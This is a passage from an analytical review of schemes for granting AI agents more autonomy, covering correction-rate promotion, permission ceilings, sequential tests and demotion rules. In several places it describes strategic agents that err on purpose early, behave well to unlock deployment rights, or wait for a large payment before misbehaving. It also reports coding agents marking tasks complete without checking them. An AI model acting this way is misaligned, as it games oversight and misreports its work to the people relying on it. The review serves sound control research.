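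ρ = (outputs that needed a person's correction) / N.

The agent moves up if it meets these conditions:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the company has a validated way to score quality, a required share of the outputs score well enough.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The agent drops a tier without a human decision if ρ exceeds a separate limit or if its inputs become too unfamiliar. It must then meet all the conditions again to be promoted.

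Because the rule requires an agent's correction rate to fall, it would never promote an agent that never needs correcting. A mediocre agent can meet this condition by luck. If an agent always needs corrections on 2% of outputs and each window has 100 outputs, it will appear to have improved about 40% of the time. A strategic agent could also make mistakes on purpose at first and then stop. The rule would probably work better without the improvement condition.

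Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may only mean reviewers have stopped reading, and they recommend planting test cases to check. Their pilot didn't test the promotion rule. It measured the quality of drafts, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. Turning an expert's material into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957, but this doesn't show when to stop reviewing the drafts.

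### Gates that an agent can't open by itself

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves limits on what any promotion rule can guarantee. In its model, the user sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do and starts it with a smaller set of permissions. The agent can lose permissions at any time but needs specified evidence to gain them, and no evidence can raise the ceiling.

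Suppose an agent may change shared code after passing 50 tests, and may deploy to customers after making 50 clean changes. An agent that wanted to deploy could earn both permissions by behaving well for long enough. So even if the agent is at a much lower level today, the user can guarantee only that it will stay within the highest level it can unlock through its own conduct.

Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent cannot show it handles a deployment tool safely if it has never been able to use one. They recommend making the most dangerous permissions depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit, a person's signature or a date. Their proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every consequential action and never underestimates its effects, and the paper has no experiments.

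Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose evidence requirements for coding agents at five levels, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. To measure how far people can rely on a coding agent's own account of its work, they examined 45 sessions from one developer. About 23% of the stretches of work that changed code ended without a check after the last edit. Of the to-do items the agent marked as complete after editing, 58% had no check between the edit and the claim. They would require this second figure to be at most 5% before letting agents build on one another's work with only sample audits.

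A promotion rule that counted the tasks an agent reported as finished would often count unchecked work. The prototype has a similar weakness, because it detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed. Nobody has tested the proposed requirements.

### Evidence from a different setting

In Shajari (2026), *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

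Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ describes the agent and the conditions it works in. A test result is valid if it is genuine and still in date. It is applicable if current conditions match those that the test covered. The company decides which permissions the remaining evidence justifies, up to a ceiling.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. When prices swing wildly, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The company might then limit the agent to simulated orders under $1,000 and require a person to approve each one, even though the agent hasn't changed. Similarly, an invoice agent's record on domestic payments might stop applying when the company starts paying suppliers abroad.

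The distinction is useful because people easily assume that a genuine record is relevant. But the framework doesn't help much in deciding when evidence from one task applies to another. Somebody still has to write that down, and if the company decides that a record of sorting invoices applies to payments, the system will accept it. Shajari acknowledges that finding dependencies nobody has listed is still a research problem.

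In a simulated trading setting, the prototype reduced permissions when evidence stopped applying, restored them when the evidence recovered, and ignored irrelevant changes. The tests didn't demonstrate the gradual expansion of permissions, which matters most for promotion.

### Releasing answers with a statistical guarantee

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* has the best evidence of any of these proposals, but it addresses a narrower problem. One AI model answers a question, another scores the answer, and the first revises it if the score is too low. A company wants to release high-scoring answers without review and send the remaining questions to experts. It has to choose the score needed for release and the number of attempts allowed.

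Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would release. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate among released answers and δ the acceptable chance of choosing a rule that exceeds it. The method guarantees that

P(the chosen rule's error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the evidence is too weak to approve any rule, every task goes to an expert. The guarantee holds for a finite sample of any size and doesn't depend on how the two models work, but it does require the following:

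- The sample tasks are independent random draws from the same mix of tasks as the later ones.
- Neither model changes after the experts' evaluation.
- The experts' verdicts are the standard for what counts as an error.
- The company fixes the candidate rules and the number of evaluations beforehand.

Considering many rules at once requires stronger evidence for each. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, a company considering only one rule could approve it after 45 evaluated answers without an error, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. The paper's experiment compared 30 rules, and its correction for this raises the requirement to as many as 88 error-free answers for a rule that allows the full ten attempts.

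The experiment used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with answers from a corrected benchmark in place of the experts' verdicts. After 1,000 evaluations, the chosen rules released answers to an average of 2.5% of new questions. After 5,000 evaluations, the average rose to 24%, and only about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer once the scoring model had given several high scores in a row, released answers to 77% to 87% of questions at the two looser score thresholds. But 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong, above the limit of 5%.

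On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% limit in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 evaluations. Approval requires many more evaluations as an error rate gets close to the limit. In a simulation, shrinking the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 1 raised the number needed from 600 to 16,300. The paper proves that this steep growth is unavoidable, no matter how the company chooses which answers to evaluate.

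The guarantee counts every error equally. A company using the method for payments would need a separate, lower limit for large ones.

### Checking until the agent passes

Fixing the number of evaluations beforehand matters because a company that keeps checking will eventually see a good result by chance. Suppose the company promotes its agent after a batch of 300 payments without a failure. An agent that fails on 1% of payments has about a 5% chance of passing one batch. If the company allows ten attempts, the agent has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once. The separate windows in *The Digital Apprentice* have this problem, and so do Utah's thresholds if a company can retry them.

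Checking one growing record repeatedly is less misleading, because each check shares most of its data with the one before. But ten evenly spaced checks with a standard two-sided 5% test still raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every task:

1. Choose a failure rate that deserves promotion, say 0.2%, and one that is too high, say 1%.
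2. After each task, calculate how much more likely the result would be at 0.2% than at 1%. For a clean task, this ratio is 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. For a failure, it is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
3. Multiply the ratios from all the tasks so far.
4. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, promote the agent when the product reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and refuse it when the product falls to 1/19.

If the agent never fails, it earns promotion after

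ln 19 / ln(0.998/0.99) ≈ 2.944 / 0.00805 ≈ 366 clean tasks.

Each failure divides the product by 5, which takes about 200 clean tasks (ln 5 / 0.00805) to offset. The company can therefore keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 for each clean task and falls by 200 for each failure. The agent is promoted at +366 and rejected at −366.

| Failures so far | Clean tasks needed for promotion | Clean tasks at or below which the company refuses promotion |
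| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 366 | None |
| 1 | 566 | None |
| 2 | 766 | 34 |
| 3 | 966 | 234 |

An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass about 5% of the time, the same as with a single batch of 300 clean payments. But an agent with a 0.2% failure rate would pass about 97% of the time, compared with 55% for the single batch. On average, the better agent would need about 570 tasks to get a decision and the worse one about 400. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would pass slightly more than half the time, so a company that can't accept that failure rate should choose lower rates.

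High-stakes tasks require a much longer clean record. If a failure costs 100 times as much and the company divides both rates by 100, the agent needs about 36,800 clean tasks. The test also assumes that tasks are independent, that the agent's failure rate stays constant, and that somebody notices every failure. An agent that strategically waits for one very large payment before misbehaving would pass easily.

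### Faster demotion and limits on exposure

Demotion should usually require less evidence than promotion, because demoting a good agent by mistake wastes some of the reviewers' time, while leaving a bad one in place can do much more harm. Khan and K S propose automatic demotion, as do Weber and Taneja. Zhang and Zhang let permissions shrink without any evidence.

The company could adapt Wald's score to decide when to demote an agent. After promotion, the score would restart at 0 and never rise above it, and the company would demote the agent if the score fell to −366. Two failures with no more than 34 clean tasks between them would be enough to reach that score. Without the cap at 0, an agent that had completed 10,000 clean tasks could fail 51 times in a row without losing its permission.

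With the cap, the company would mistakenly demote an agent with a steady 0.2% failure rate about once every 5,300 tasks. If the agent's failure rate rose to 1%, the company would demote it after about 310 tasks on average, and if the rate rose to 10%, after about 20. Statisticians call this kind of score a CUSUM chart. A single serious failure, such as sending money to a thief, should be enough for demotion.

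Demotion also has to stop pending actions. Shajari describes an order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. If nobody checks the order again, it goes through under the old limit. The proposed system numbers each version of the agent's permissions and rejects orders that carry an outdated number.

Fraud can take weeks to detect, so demotion may come too late. A company can reduce the damage by capping the total value of unconfirmed payments, for example at $20,000. Unlike a loss budget, this cap applies before anyone knows whether money has been lost. It also works against a strategic agent, whose past conduct gives no warning.

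Zhang and Zhang suggest limiting the number of consequential actions that each permission covers. They also point out that an agent's permissions tend to grow, since evidence accumulates and nobody revokes old ones. Removing unused permissions reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes. But it doesn't improve the worst case, because an agent that earned a permission by behaving well could earn it again in the same way.

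### Whether a record survives a new model, prompt or tool

When a company updates its agent's model, the agent's existing track record is for the previous version. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate after a change to the model, prompts, tools or working environment, with a faster procedure for minor changes.

Zhang and Zhang propose that the user decide in advance which changes leave a permission in force, and suspend the permission after any other change. Their list of relevant changes also includes new memories, helper agents and changes to the monitoring. Even moving to the next step of the same task can matter. When a coding agent goes from testing code to publishing it, the agent itself may be unchanged, but its mistakes now affect other people.

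Shajari offers three responses to a change in the agent:

- Suspend the risky permissions until new tests are complete.
- Keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
- Keep everything if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of change.

Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, people's corrections can affect the agent's later outputs within hours, so the agent changes even without an update. That should make it better at the job, but each window then measures a slightly different agent.

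Giving a new version partial credit for the old version's record weakens the test considerably. Suppose the company starts the new version at +183 on Wald's score, halfway to promotion. If its true failure rate is 1%, its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 23%. To justify the credit, the company would need separate evidence that the two versions behave alike.

Some of that evidence is easy to collect. Khan and K S propose running the old and new versions of an agent on identical tasks and demoting the agent if the results get worse. Passing this test could justify letting the invoice agent keep its permission to sort invoices. It would be weaker evidence for payments, since a replay can't reproduce how suppliers and fraudsters would respond to the new version.

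Restarting the test after every model update may also be impractical. At five payments a day, 366 clean payments take about 73 days. If the developer updated the model every two months, the agent would never finish the test. The company would have to delay updates, find more low-value payments to test on, or keep a clerk approving payments.

### Waiting for a fixed time

Some rules depend on elapsed time instead of results. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making AI more capable. He described this as an experiment.

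Zhang and Zhang include calendar conditions among the gates that an agent can't open by itself, because it can't shorten the wait by behaving well. These conditions also involve no test that it could pass by luck after repeated attempts.

But a wait can keep out a bad model only if somebody tests the model in the meantime and can extend the wait. The amount of evidence also depends on how many tasks the model does in those 14 days. By the 3/n formula, 1,500 clean tasks suggest a failure rate below 0.2%, but 100 suggest only that it is below 3%. Some problems also take much longer to surface, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 incident that Anthropic took seven months to find.

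A company could combine time and task requirements, as the FAA does when it requires both a year of experience and a low rate of engine shutdowns. The time requirement would help catch failures that surface late, and the task requirement would ensure there was enough work to judge.

### Evidence from the tasks a rule would unlock

Asking where the evidence comes from separates these proposals better than their numbers of levels do:

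| Proposal | Does any of its evidence come from the tasks it would unlock? |
| --- | --- |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Only if the evaluator chooses to include them |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Yes, but with a person approving each output |
| Zhang and Zhang | Not for a tool the agent has never had, unless somebody else supplies the evidence |
| *Soei* | Partly, from test tasks and from work at lower levels |
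| Shajari | Only if the company requires it |
| *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* | Yes, because experts judge answers that the rule would release |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Not required |

Both clear cases of "yes" depend on a person being able to judge the agent's work before it takes effect. This is reasonable for a question about a financial report, where an expert can recalculate the answer. Human review is less reliable for a forged change of bank details, because the clerk may be looking at the same convincing email as the agent.

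In *The Digital Apprentice*, the last promotion also removes the approver, although the record contains no case in which the agent acted without one. The company could fill that gap by adding a tier between "draft" and "autonomous" that uses random release, as the two lenders did. If the agent made one in ten small payments alone and only those counted towards Wald's score, a flawless agent would need about 3,660 small payments to come in before it reached 366 counted payments.
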